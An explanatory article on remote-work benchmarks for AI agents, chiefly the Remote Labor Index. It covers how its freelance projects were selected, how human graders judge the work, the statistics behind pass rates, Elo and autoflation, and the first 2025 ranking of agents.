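# Remote-work benchmarks and the ranking of frontier AI models

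## What remote-work benchmarks are and who runs them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking them, that researchers use to compare AI models. Remote-work benchmarks use tasks that people do for pay on a computer, such as drawing a floor plan or drafting a legal memo. The AI must deliver the finished work, and the score reflects how often, or how nearly, that work is good enough. Evaluators use the scores to rank frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The best-known remote-work benchmark is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects. Its top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to a reported 41.3% in November 2026.

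The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI created the index. CAIS is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. In 2023 it published an open letter on extinction risk (mentioned in its newsletter, *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*). Scale AI sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in the paper *Remote Labor Index* and hoped it would give policymakers and the public an agreed measure of how far AI can automate paid work.

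Most older benchmarks resemble exams. A question in chemistry or law has a known answer, and a program can compare the model's answer with it. Coding tests are closer to work because the model has to produce something that runs, but a program can still check the code by running it on prepared cases. An advertisement has no single correct answer, since two good animators would make different videos and a client might happily pay for either. A video can also meet every written requirement and still look too amateurish to use. Mazeika and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried marking each project against a detailed checklist, and they dropped the checklists. Remote-work tasks are also larger. At the launch, Scale AI described the aim as finding out whether an AI can complete a freelancer's whole project, which is harder than helping with parts of it.

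OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released a forerunner of these benchmarks, SWE-Lancer, in February 2025. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contained more than 1,400 freelance software jobs worth over $1 million in real payments, and end-to-end tests checked whether the code for each job worked.

### One commission, from brief to video

In one project in the index, a client called Skyline Tree Services wants a flat 2D animated advertisement of about 60 seconds that explains how the firm looks after trees and encourages viewers to trust it. The only input file is a recording, VoiceOver.wav, which the animation has to follow. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows frames from the professional's video next to frames from three AI versions.

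A model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is a trained system that takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot do this job by itself because it has no way to open a folder or save a video. An agent is a model equipped with software, called a scaffold, that lets it act over many steps.

The scaffold sends the model the brief and a list of tools. The model replies with an instruction, perhaps a command to transcribe the voiceover. The scaffold runs the command and sends back the result, and the model issues its next instruction. Over many rounds, the agent could time a storyboard to the speech, draw the figures, render the frames, join them to the audio and take screenshots to look for mistakes. It ends by saving a video file, which is the deliverable that the graders will see.

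For its 2026 tests, CAIS used the coding agents that the developers sell, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's. It added a tool that lets each agent view a screen, click and type, and gave each one a Linux desktop with more than 30 applications, including the video editor Kdenlive.

The scaffold can change a model's score a good deal. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds, and it succeeded on 1.7% of projects using typed commands and 0.8% operating a desktop by mouse and keyboard. Both figures are so low that the gap rests on a couple of projects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, found that the typed-command scaffold also strongly encouraged agents to make videos with Veo 3, a video generator from Google. Veo renders written words badly, so an agent that made the Skyline advertisement this way would lose marks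 for the faults of another company's product. A score on a leaderboard, the published table that ranks models, therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, even where only the model is named.

Every round of the loop also costs money, because developers charge for the text that a model reads and writes. A budget cap is the most an agent may spend on computation for one task. In the index's first tests, in 2025, the cap of $30 hardly mattered, since no agent exceeded it and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to produce. The cap did matter by 2026, when the Center for AI Safety set a default of $50 per project but allowed $150 for Fable 5, whose higher prices would otherwise have stopped it partway through many jobs. It is hard to say which cap would be fair. An expensive model can do less work under the same cap, but if it gets a higher one, the comparison no longer shows what a client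 would get for the same money.

### What the designers have to decide

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, published Brand and Burnham's review in February 2026. The review compares the Remote Labor Index with two other tests, OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents. Mercor recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI developers.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
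|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Written by experts from 44 occupations | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers |
| Average human working time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the professional's work | Preferred to the professional's work, or a tie | Meets written criteria |
| Who grades | People | People | An AI judge |
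| Web access for the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public tasks | 10 of 240 | 220 of 1,320 | All 480 |

The advantage of using past projects is that somebody wanted the result and a professional produced it. Tasks written for a test can cover occupations that freelancers seldom work in, but their realism depends on the writer. Mercor's experts, for instance, used language models to make their tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how much less like ordinary office work this had made the tasks. A third source of tasks is an employer's own workload, which Epoch AI has tried using. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on jobs that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard for an employee.

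Designers also disagree about which fields to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design and quantitative trading, and it deliberately leaves out government and real estate. They argue that many tasks already don't justify the price of the best models, so a test of those models should concentrate on work where they will matter most. That is sensible for someone deciding whether to pay for a frontier model, but it makes GDPx a poor guide to how much of all paid work AI can do, which is what most headlines are about.

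The finished work then has to be graded. In the Skyline case, a program could confirm that the file opens, runs for about 60 seconds and contains the voiceover. It could not judge whether the animation would make viewers trust a tree surgeon. People can judge that, but the evaluator must pay them again for every new model. An AI judge, a model or agent that grades in place of people, is much cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built one but decided against relying on it for absolute scores. Proper grading requires opening the files in the right professional software and using that software competently. Today's agents are weakest at this, so a judge made from the same models shares the weakness. This matters less where the criteria are mostly factual. Brand and Burnham thought an AI judge was reasonable for APEX-Agents, whose graders check self-contained statements about law and finance.

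Agents can use the web, as a freelancer can, but the index's designers block certain sites because some finished projects are already online. CAIS and Scale AI also keep 230 of the 240 projects private to guard against contamination. If tasks and model answers are public, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then reproduce an answer without being able to do the work. As a result of this secrecy, outsiders can't inspect most of the test or run it. Brand and Burnham had only ten examples to look at when they wanted to know why the projects took people so long. By contrast, OpenAI released 220 GDPval tasks, which was enough for another evaluator to build its own version.

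### Pass rates and Elo scores

A pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so 12 acceptable deliverables from 240 attempts is a pass rate of 5%. In the Remote Labor Index, the pass rate is called the automation rate. It is the share of projects on which graders find the AI's deliverable at least as good as the human professional's finished work (the reference deliverable).

This measure is easy to understand and is tied to a standard outside the test, which is whether a client would accept the work. It is also coarse. All the agents in the index's first ranking scored between 0.8% and 2.5%, and an agent whose advertisement needed one more hour of work got zero for it, just like an agent that returned a corrupt file.

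Some percentages can be mistaken for pass rates. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported 65% for the leading models on Epoch's own tasks. This is the share of items the output met on a rubric, a written list of criteria, not the share of jobs done. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the output on every task if an employee had submitted it.

An Elo score, a method borrowed from chess, measures agents against each other. Graders look at two agents' deliverables for the same project and choose the better one. After many such comparisons, a statistical procedure gives each agent a rating R that best accounts for the results, on the assumption that

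P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400)).

Two agents with equal Elo ratings each have a one-half probability of winning a comparison, and an agent with a 400-point lead has a probability of 10/11. In the first results that Mazeika and colleagues published, Manus, a commercial general-purpose agent, had a rating of 509 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411. Manus should therefore win 1/(1 + 10^((411 − 509)/400)) of their comparisons, or about 64%. Their pass rates were 2.5% and 0.8%, too low to show much about how the two agents compare. The Elo comparison also uses all the projects that both agents failed.

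Elo scores measure only the differences between agents, so adding 300 points to every score changes nothing, and the top-ranked agent may still do poor work. Mazeika and colleagues gave their scale a fixed reference point by including the human professionals and setting their rating at 1,000. The ratings are still fitted to all the comparisons at once, so they can be inaccurate for a single pairing. For example, the formula gives Manus a nearly 6% chance against the human, although graders accepted its work on only 2.5% of projects.

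Both kinds of score come from a limited number of tasks, and another set of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different result. A confidence interval is the range of true scores compatible with the measured one. For example, if a model succeeds at 10 of 100 tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 6% to 17%. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists automation rates without confidence intervals.

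### Who does the testing

Developers often test their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a score of 72.6% for the model on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. A developer knows how to get the best out of its model, which is useful for measuring the model's peak performance. It also chooses the set-up and which results to publish.

A third-party evaluator tests models that it did not develop. CAIS and Scale AI do this for the Remote Labor Index. Artificial Analysis is also a third-party evaluator. It runs the same tests on models from many developers, and it built the independent version of GDPval. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

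Even such an evaluator depends on the developer for access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis had Fable 5 before its launch, and that Anthropic's safety system diverted questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on about 8% of the tasks. A small part of Fable 5's score therefore reflects Opus 4.8's answers. Anthropic did not release a related model, Mythos 5, to the public, so evaluators who rely on public access could not test it.

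METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the model to be well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research, and reported that METR's testing was consistent with that conclusion. Someone who reads only Anthropic's document sees the developer's summary of METR's findings. How far they can rely on that summary depends on whether METR can also publish its own account, and on what Anthropic may cut from it.

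Organizations can also republish scores from benchmarks they do not run. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, for example, takes its results from the leaderboards of CAIS and Scale AI, so an automation rate that appears on all three sites is a single measurement.

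## The Remote Labor Index: how its 240 projects were chosen

Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index from work that people had already finished. They bought most of it from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire people for jobs. Each project consists of a brief, any files the client supplied, the professional's finished work and, in most cases, the hours it took and the price. The automation rate is a share of these 240 projects, so its meaning depends on how they were chosen.

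### From 64 categories to 23

The Remote Labor Index defines the range of remote work using Upwork's job list, which has 12 broad fields, such as design or legal work, and 64 narrower categories. It rejects O*NET, a widely used database of American occupations, because O*NET's units are too vague to show what a test covers. For example, one O*NET activity is "Retrieve information from electronic sources", which almost every office job involves. O*NET also describes what people do over years in an occupation, whereas clients often hire a freelancer for one self-contained piece of work.

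The designers then removed categories that did not suit a standard test. They excluded photography because it requires physical labour, and project management because one person cannot do it alone. Most jobs in a category also had to be complete projects, not open-ended contracts. Tutoring and customer support were unsuitable because they depend on conversation, and an agent in this test has nobody to talk to and is told not to ask questions. The designers also avoided jobs that involve a client's live systems, such as testing a website, and jobs that collect data from sites where bots are unwelcome. They left out search-engine optimisation, which means getting a web page to appear higher in search results, because it takes time to show any effect and graders needed to judge the work immediately. They left out desktop software because graders needed to see the work in a web-based viewer.

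The designers left out content writing and related categories for a different reason. AI could already do many of these projects, which therefore "would not provide much information". They excluded only whole categories for this reason, not individual projects that a model had solved. Leaving them out makes sense for a test that has to tell models apart for several years, but it lowers the automation rate relative to the freelance market as a whole. If writing made up a tenth of all projects and an agent could do 80% of it, the top score in October 2025 would have been 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 10%, instead of 2.5%. The same adjustment adds only about four points to the 41.3% of November 2026.

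The designers list 18 exclusions from 64 categories and say that 45 remained, although the correct figure is 46. The finished index has projects from only 23, so more categories dropped out after this stage than during it, and the written rules do not explain these later losses. For example, bookkeeping, network administration, civil engineering and machine learning are not among the 18 exclusions, but they are also missing from the list of final categories, which has 22 names instead of the stated 23. Perhaps no freelancer offered a suitable project in these fields, or the designers rejected the ones they got.

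A category can also be on the list even if its most typical work is excluded. For example, the list includes "Language Tutoring & Interpretation", although the rules exclude live lessons. The figure of 23 categories out of 64 therefore overstates how much of Upwork the index covers.

### Buying and cleaning the samples

According to Scale AI, 358 freelancers supplied work and the initial collection had 550 projects. Brand and Burnham report that all the freelancers had worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on Upwork. The designers paid between $15 and $200 for each sample, averaging $41. At that average, 550 samples cost about $22,500, the same as the price of the most expensive project in the index.

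Freelancers had to confirm that they had the right to sell the work. A client who pays for a design often receives the rights to it, so this requirement probably excluded a good deal of confidential and corporate work.

The designers also ran a "long-tail" collection, presumably to reach rarer kinds of work. They either bought each of these projects or got its author's permission to link to it. The paper's counts by source are 207, 7 and 33, which add up to 247, not 240. The seven projects may have been counted twice, since 207 and 33 add up to 240.

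Fewer than half of the 550 projects remained after cleaning. The designers kept a project only if the brief and files contained everything needed to do the job and a reasonable client would have accepted the professional's result. They blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones, so the name Skyline Tree Services, the client in the animated advertisement, may be invented. Where a freelancer had sent low-resolution images, they asked for better ones. They rewrote every brief under the same three headings (the work, the material provided and the deliverables) and kept the client's wording where they could. When files would not open in the viewer, they converted some, for instance from Adobe Illustrator files to layered PDFs, and improved the viewer to handle others. They dropped any project that still could not be displayed.

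The resulting briefs are more complete than what a freelancer usually starts with. Clients often leave things out of a first message, and the freelancer asks about them, shows a draft and revises it. The professional who produced a reference deliverable may have done this, but the agent gets only the written brief, so the designers had to make sure it was complete. Some professionals also delivered extra features that the final brief does not request, and the designers tell graders to ignore them.

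### An apartment, in more than 30 files

One of the ten public projects is an interior design job. The client wants three designs for an apartment's existing bathroom, with a wall-hung toilet in a fixed position, and six furniture layouts for the whole apartment. The designer must then choose a final layout and draw detailed plans for it.

The main input is a scanned cadastral plan, a drawing used in official property records. It labels each room with a number and its area in square metres, and the brief explains which room each number refers to. The client also supplies an enlarged plan of the bathroom, photographs of it and a sheet of extra measurements. According to the Center for AI Safety, there are 12 input files. Some details are easy to miss, such as the door from the living room to the veranda, which is shown on the sheet of measurements.

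For each bathroom design, the client wants at least three rendered views, including one from above, a materials board, images of the wall finishes, and the 3D model in two formats. Each furniture layout needs its own PDF with dimensions in feet and inches, although the source plan is metric, and a single CAD file must contain all six layouts. The final layout also needs separate plans for lighting, toilet installation, electrical outlets and floor finishes. The client also wants a clean, to-scale tracing of the original plan as both a CAD drawing and a PDF. These requirements add up to more than 30 files, which must be consistent, so any change to a wall in the tracing must also be made in all six layouts.

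The reference deliverable is the set of drawings, renders and models that the human designer made. Anyone can view it, because the Center for AI Safety's *The RLI public set* provides the brief, the inputs and the professional's files for all ten public projects. The designer reported spending 22 hours on the job, and Brand and Burnham note that it was the most expensive of the ten. They attribute the long hours to the many fiddly details in multimedia work. A set of 3D animations advertising earbuds took a freelancer 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a specified list of instruments took 30.

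### Hours, prices and hourly pay

The freelancers reported the hours and prices themselves.

| | Working time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 11.5 hours | $200 |
| Mean | 28.9 hours | $632.60 |
| Largest | 450 hours | $22,500 |
| Share of projects with a figure | 84% | 95% |

Both means are far above the medians because a few projects are enormous. The designers found that hours and prices are each roughly log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For such a distribution,

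mean / median = exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. For working time, 28.9/11.5 gives σ ≈ 1.36. About two thirds of projects should then lie within a factor of e^1.36, or 3.9, of the median, which is between 3 and 45 hours. The same calculation for price gives a range of about $44 to $910. Only about a quarter of the projects should take longer than the mean of 28.9 hours, so it is misleading to call the index a test of jobs that take people several days. Most of the jobs take a day or two.

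The prices add up to $143,991. Brand and Burnham give the average price as $600, which is this total divided by all 240 projects. The mean of $632.60 is higher because it leaves out the 5% of projects that have no price. The most expensive project accounts for almost 16% of the total, so any score that weights projects by price depends heavily on it.

Dividing the mean price by the mean time gives about $22 an hour. This is close to total pay divided by total hours, so large projects dominate it. Dividing the median price by the median time gives about $17, a better estimate for a typical project. If price and time are jointly log-normal, $17 is also the median hourly rate. Hourly rates vary widely. The Remote Labor Index reports a correlation of 0.785 between price and time. If that figure refers to the logarithms, about two thirds of the projects paid between $7 and $45 an hour.

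At these rates, a long project is not necessarily valuable. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than an average project in the index, even though the project takes a freelancer more than ten times as long.

It is hard to say how accurate the figures are. Many freelancers gave round numbers, and where someone gave a range, the designers used its midpoint. Brand and Burnham see the correlation between hours and prices as some evidence that the hours are fairly realistic. But the same person supplied both numbers, so a freelancer who had forgotten how long a job took could have estimated the hours from the price and a usual hourly rate. The two would then agree closely even if the hours were wrong.

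Some of the project prices are estimates rather than payments. In their appendix, the designers say that clients paid for the majority of the projects, and that a price is either what the freelancer earned or the freelancer's estimate of a fair price for redoing the work from scratch. Yet when Scale AI launched the index, it wrote that the freelancers who did the work had "earned a combined $143,991", and The Washington Post (2026) also described the projects as paid work. The $143,991 therefore combines earnings and estimates in unknown proportions. An estimate may be higher than what a client would have agreed to after bargaining. The actual payments, on the other hand, understate what the same work would cost now, because the designers did not adjust for inflation and most of the projects with a known date were up to five years old.

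### Whether the projects represent freelance work

Scale AI's launch announcement also stated that the projects represent "a true distribution" of complete, economically valuable tasks. The best evidence for this is a comparison with Upwork, for which the designers randomly sampled 60 freelancers and recorded the hours and earnings for 275 jobs they had completed. Scale AI concludes that the index's projects "mirror the complexity of real freelance work" and far exceed earlier benchmarks in this respect.

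That is a sensible but rough check on the size of the projects. The 275 jobs come from only 60 freelancers, an average of between four and five each, and one freelancer's jobs tend to resemble each other, so the sample is less informative than 275 independently chosen jobs would be. Two sets of jobs can also have the same average length and price but involve quite different work.

The designers also compared the kinds of work. They had a language model sort the project briefs into software, research and writing, and everything else. To get a matching breakdown for Upwork, they gave the model the names of Upwork's categories, not a sample of jobs. Every category therefore has equal weight, however many clients use it, so the designers matched the range of services on offer rather than what clients buy. They acknowledge that actual jobs on Upwork lean more towards software than this breakdown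 suggests.

The selected projects lean heavily towards video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. Music composition alone makes up about 6% of the index. Brand and Burnham attribute this skew to the requirement that graders be able to judge the output by eye or ear. The final categories include nothing from four of Upwork's 12 fields: customer service, IT and networking, sales and marketing, and writing.

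Upwork chose different kinds of jobs from the same marketplace for its own test, the Human+Agent Productivity Index. It started with 322 fixed-price jobs that clients had posted, approved and paid for. The company deliberately chose simple ones, and 90% had budgets between $10 and $200, while about half of the Remote Labor Index's projects cost $200 or more. Upwork also included the writing and sales work that Mazeika and colleagues left out, such as a list of marketing contacts at American app companies and a 500-word blog post for a doctor's website.

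Upwork says that the vast majority of work on its platform is open-ended or highly complex, and so unsuitable for agents. It has an interest in that conclusion because it earns its money by connecting clients with human freelancers. If Upwork is right, the Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary Upwork jobs in difficulty but still omits the open-ended ones. Even the blog post, which a benchmark can include, was not quite self-contained, because the client wanted it as a trial for a job of more than 45 hours a week.

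The freelancers chose which old projects to offer, which is another source of bias, though its direction is unclear. Some may have sent their best work to impress, which would give the AI an unusually good reference to match, but for $41 others may have sent whatever was quickest to find. Brand and Burnham worry that such small payments gave people little reason to pass on all the details of the original job. The designers could have avoided the bias by randomly sampling completed jobs from Upwork's records with the clients' consent, but they would have needed the company's cooperation.

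Excluding writing projects makes the score lower than it would be for freelance work in general. Excluding jobs that require negotiation, teamwork or months of responsibility may raise it, because agents could do worse at those. The paper acknowledges that an AI could score 100% on the index and still perform worse than people on types of work that it leaves out.

### Keeping the answers out of the models

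The ten public projects appear to count toward leaderboard scores, although Scale AI says that it uses only the 230 private ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, for example, is 2.08%, which is 5 out of 240, whereas 5 out of 230 would be 2.17%. The other early scores are also multiples of 1/240, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists Fable 5 as tested on 218 of the 240 projects. If the public projects do count, a model that had learned all ten answers could gain as much as 4.2 percentage points. That is more than the top score in October 2025, but only about a tenth of the top score reported in November 2026.

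Private projects can also leak, because freelancers show old work in their portfolios and clients publish the advertisements and logos they paid for. The benchmark's designers can block only the websites they know about, and Brand and Burnham observe that archives and other sites may hold copies of the same material. Blocking also doesn't help if a portfolio was already in a model's training data. The long-tail projects seem especially exposed, since the designers had permission to link to some of that work.

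Testing could also leak projects into training data. To run a commercial model, the evaluators usually have to send the brief and input files to its developer's servers, and they rely on the developer not to keep them for training. The agent never receives the reference deliverable, so only the brief and input files could leak this way.

Brand and Burnham expect online solutions to have little effect overall, and the nature of the work supports their view. A model that has memorised the answer to an exam question can write it down. Seeing a few frames of an animated advertisement helps an agent much less, because it still has to produce a minute of video in time with a voiceover. Replacing client names also makes the originals harder to find.

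Keeping the benchmark's projects secret does not stop a developer from buying its own collection of Upwork projects and training a model on them. Mazeika and colleagues paid only about $22,500 for their samples, so cost would not be much of an obstacle. The developer would break no rule, and its model might improve at making floor plans and product animations. But the model's score would rise faster than its ability at remote work it was not trained on.

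## The Remote Labor Index: how work is graded, and the first ranking

For each project in the Remote Labor Index, an AI agent produces a folder of files, and people judge whether the work is good enough. Mazeika and colleagues asked trained workers and subject experts to compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's.

### Grading a dashboard

One project is to build an interactive dashboard about the World Happiness Report, which scores countries by how happy their people are. The client supplies a spreadsheet of scores. The dashboard must have a map shaded by score, and pointing at a country must show its name and exact score. A second chart must show more detail and highlight whichever country the visitor selects on the map.

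The evaluator first looks at the brief, the spreadsheet and the freelancer's dashboard to learn what the client wanted and what a finished job looks like, then opens the AI's version. Both run in a web-based viewer that Mazeika and colleagues built for the index, which displays dozens of file formats. Agents receive the list of formats before they start work, so they can choose one the viewer can open.

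The AI dashboards for this project looked adequate at first glance, The Washington Post reported. On closer examination, some countries had no data, pieces of text overlapped, and legends had the wrong colours or none. An evaluator who only glanced at the page could miss all of this. After examining the files, the evaluator writes a justification and chooses one of three ratings:

1. The AI's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the reference deliverable, or its quality is much lower, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
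2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the reference deliverable, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The AI's work meets the standard for a 2, and its overall quality is higher than the reference deliverable's.

Ratings of 2 and 3 both count as a pass. A happiness map with missing countries would presumably get a 1.

Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average and had a soft limit of 20. The average is low partly because they had instructions to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Twenty minutes is plenty for a dashboard but tight for the apartment project, which has more than 30 files. Even an evaluator who skipped the brief and the reference deliverable would have less than 40 seconds for each AI file. Mazeika and colleagues expected grading to take longer as the AI's work improved and glaring errors became rarer.

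A majority of evaluators decides the result. The paper's main text describes three independent evaluations per project, while the appendix gives two or three. The verdict is the same either way, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. Grading one agent on all 240 projects takes about 91 hours of paid work with two evaluators per project and 137 with three.

### Taking the client's point of view

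An ugly, confusing dashboard could still have an accurate map and two linked charts, and so meet every item on a rubric. Mazeika and colleagues therefore dropped rubrics and asked evaluators for one overall judgement, as reviewers give on a scientific paper or a grant application. This is also faster, since an evaluator who finds a fatal flaw need not work through the rest of a list, but it makes the grade depend more on the evaluator's taste.

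Evaluators are told to judge the work as a reasonable client would, to limit the role of taste. Brand and Burnham object that little is known about how evaluators do this. A client spending their own money might examine the work quite differently from a paid evaluator, who may go by how it looks.

The evaluator training described in the paper's appendix partly addresses this objection. Before they started, evaluators studied videos and documents that taught them to look for typical AI faults, such as unreadable text in images, or an ordinary image where the client had asked for vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size. They also learned to excuse any minor flaw or omission in the AI's work that also appeared in the freelancer's. But evaluators still lack a client's stake in the result, because they don't have to put the dashboard on a website and answer for its mistakes.

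Evaluators also know which deliverable came from an AI, since they use the human's as the standard. Some may grade the AI's work more harshly for that reason, particularly after training that lists common AI faults.

The rating scale also has no score for work that is acceptable but worse than the professional's. If the freelancer's dashboard is superb and the AI's is merely good, a client might still accept the AI's version, so it doesn't fit the description of a 1. But it isn't as good as the reference deliverable, so it doesn't fit a 2 either. The index treats "at least as good as the professional's work" and "acceptable to a client" as the same standard. The two differ even more when the AI's work is cheaper, because a client might accept for $3 what they would send back at $200.

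### How often evaluators agree

Two evaluators gave the same verdict 94.4% of the time, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as high reliability. But agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Suppose evaluators ignored the work altogether and each passed a random share q of it. Two of them would both pass a deliverable with probability q² and both fail it with probability (1 − q)², so they would agree with probability

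q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q).

If q is 3%, they agree 94.2% of the time. The paper does not report how often individual evaluators passed work, so the 3% is only an illustration, but it is close to the agents' final scores. An evaluator who rejected every project without opening a file would match the final verdict on at least 97.5% of any agent's projects.

Percentage agreement ignores chance, as Scale AI itself has explained in an account of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for it. If Pa is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, then

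κ = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If q is 3%, kappa is (0.944 − 0.9418)/(1 − 0.9418), or about 0.04. If q is 5%, chance agreement falls to 90.5% and kappa rises to 0.41. The 94.4% figure is therefore compatible with almost no agreement beyond chance or with a fair amount, and neither the paper nor its appendix gives a chance-corrected figure.

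A useful figure would be the share of passes that a second evaluator confirms. In the 5% example, the evaluators disagree on 5.6% of deliverables. By symmetry, the first evaluator alone passes half of those, or 2.8% of all deliverables. Since the first evaluator passes 5% in total, both pass 2.2%, and the second confirms only 44% of the first one's passes.

The other checks on the grading are more reassuring. Members of the research team re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had passed, which was feasible because so few had passed. Majority voting removes many careless mistakes. If each evaluator wrongly passed 3% of deliverables at random, a majority of three would wrongly pass only about 0.3%. However, voting does not help when a deliverable looks good enough on the surface to mislead all three evaluators.

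Rejections were checked less thoroughly. Two of the paper's co-authors graded AI work from 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case in which evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work. If a share f of all verdicts were wrong rejections, the chance of finding none in 50 would be (1 − f)^50, which falls to 5% when f is 5.8%. The true share could therefore be anything up to about 5.8%, or 14 of 240 projects, which is more than twice as many as the best agent passed. The real number was probably much smaller, since AI work in 2025 often had obvious faults. Still, any remaining grading errors are more likely to have lowered the scores than raised them.

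For the Elo scores, an evaluator compares two AI deliverables for the same project, using the human deliverable as a guide, and judges which is closer to completing the job and which has the higher overall quality. The evaluator can call a tie on either question. The completion judgment decides the comparison unless both agents succeeded, in which case the quality judgment does. Evaluators took 17.4 minutes per comparison on average, with a limit of 30.

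Two evaluators reached the same result (one agent, the other agent or a tie) 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, compared with 22% at random. In the other 37%, one evaluator saw a winner and the other saw a tie, so they disagreed mostly about whether a difference was worth counting rather than about which work was better. The 56.9% figure is better evidence of careful grading than the 94.4%, because evaluators could not reach it just by rejecting everything.

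Mazeika and colleagues predicted that agreement on the automation rate would fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested countering this with more experienced evaluators and more time. The 94.4% agreement comes from grading 2025 agents and may not hold for later ones.

### Four ways to add up the results

The index turns these judgements into four measures. The automation rate is the share of projects with a rating of 2 or 3. The Elo score combines the comparisons between agents with the ratings against the human. Each pair of agents was compared on at least 10 projects, and typically on 25. In principle, an agent could score above the human score of 1,000 by producing better work than the professionals.

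"Dollars earned" adds up the human prices of the projects an agent passes, up to $143,991 for the whole index. No client pays the agent, and a client who knew that an AI could do a $200 job for a few dollars would probably offer less.

Autoflation is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole bundle of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one. In symbols,

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human price, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human price.

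If an AI fails a project, its cost for that project counts as infinite, so the buyer pays the human price unless another agent succeeds. The following example has three invented projects and two agents.

| Project | Human price | Agent A | Agent B | Cheapest acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | Passes, costs $5 | Passes, costs $2 | $2 |
| Dashboard | $200 | Passes, costs $8 | Fails | $8 |
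| 3D animation | $700 | Fails | Fails | $700 |
| Total | $1,000 | | | $710 |

Autoflation is 1 − 710/1,000, or 29%. Agent A passes two of the three projects, so its automation rate is 67% and it earns $300. The Scale AI leaderboard describes a different measure, "cost savings", which averages an agent's percentage saving over all projects. Agent A saves 95% on the logo, 96% on the dashboard and nothing on the animation, so its cost savings come to 64%. This is more than double the autoflation because the average gives the $700 animation and the $100 logo equal weight.

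Autoflation describes a whole set of agents, and adding another agent can raise it but never lower it. Mazeika and colleagues show the 2025 result only in a chart, but their dollar figures set limits on it. Manus alone completed projects that passed and were worth about 1.2% of the total. If no two agents had passed on the same project, their combined passes would have been worth $6,626, or 4.6%. Allowing for the small cost of computation, autoflation must have been between roughly 1% and 4.6%. The researchers audited every pass because a single wrong one on the most expensive project would have added almost 16 percentage points.

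The formula also assumes that the buyer knows in advance which agent will succeed. A real buyer has to pay for failed attempts and check every result to find the good work. At the average cost of $2.34, one attempt at each of the 240 projects costs about $560. Checking each result once for 11.4 minutes takes 46 hours, which costs about $775 at the index's typical rate of $17 an hour. Because so few attempts succeed, the buyer would spend over $1,300 to get work worth $1,720, even if Manus cost no more than the average agent and the checker made no mistakes.

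### The ranking of October 2025

The first ranking covered six agents, one of them in two versions. They were Manus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer. These scores are out of date, as the Center for AI Safety has since reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | Elo score | Dollars earned |
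|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 (typed commands) | 1.7% | 4 | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 454 | $520 |
| GPT-5 (desktop) | 0.8% | 2 | 431 | $858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 411 | $210 |

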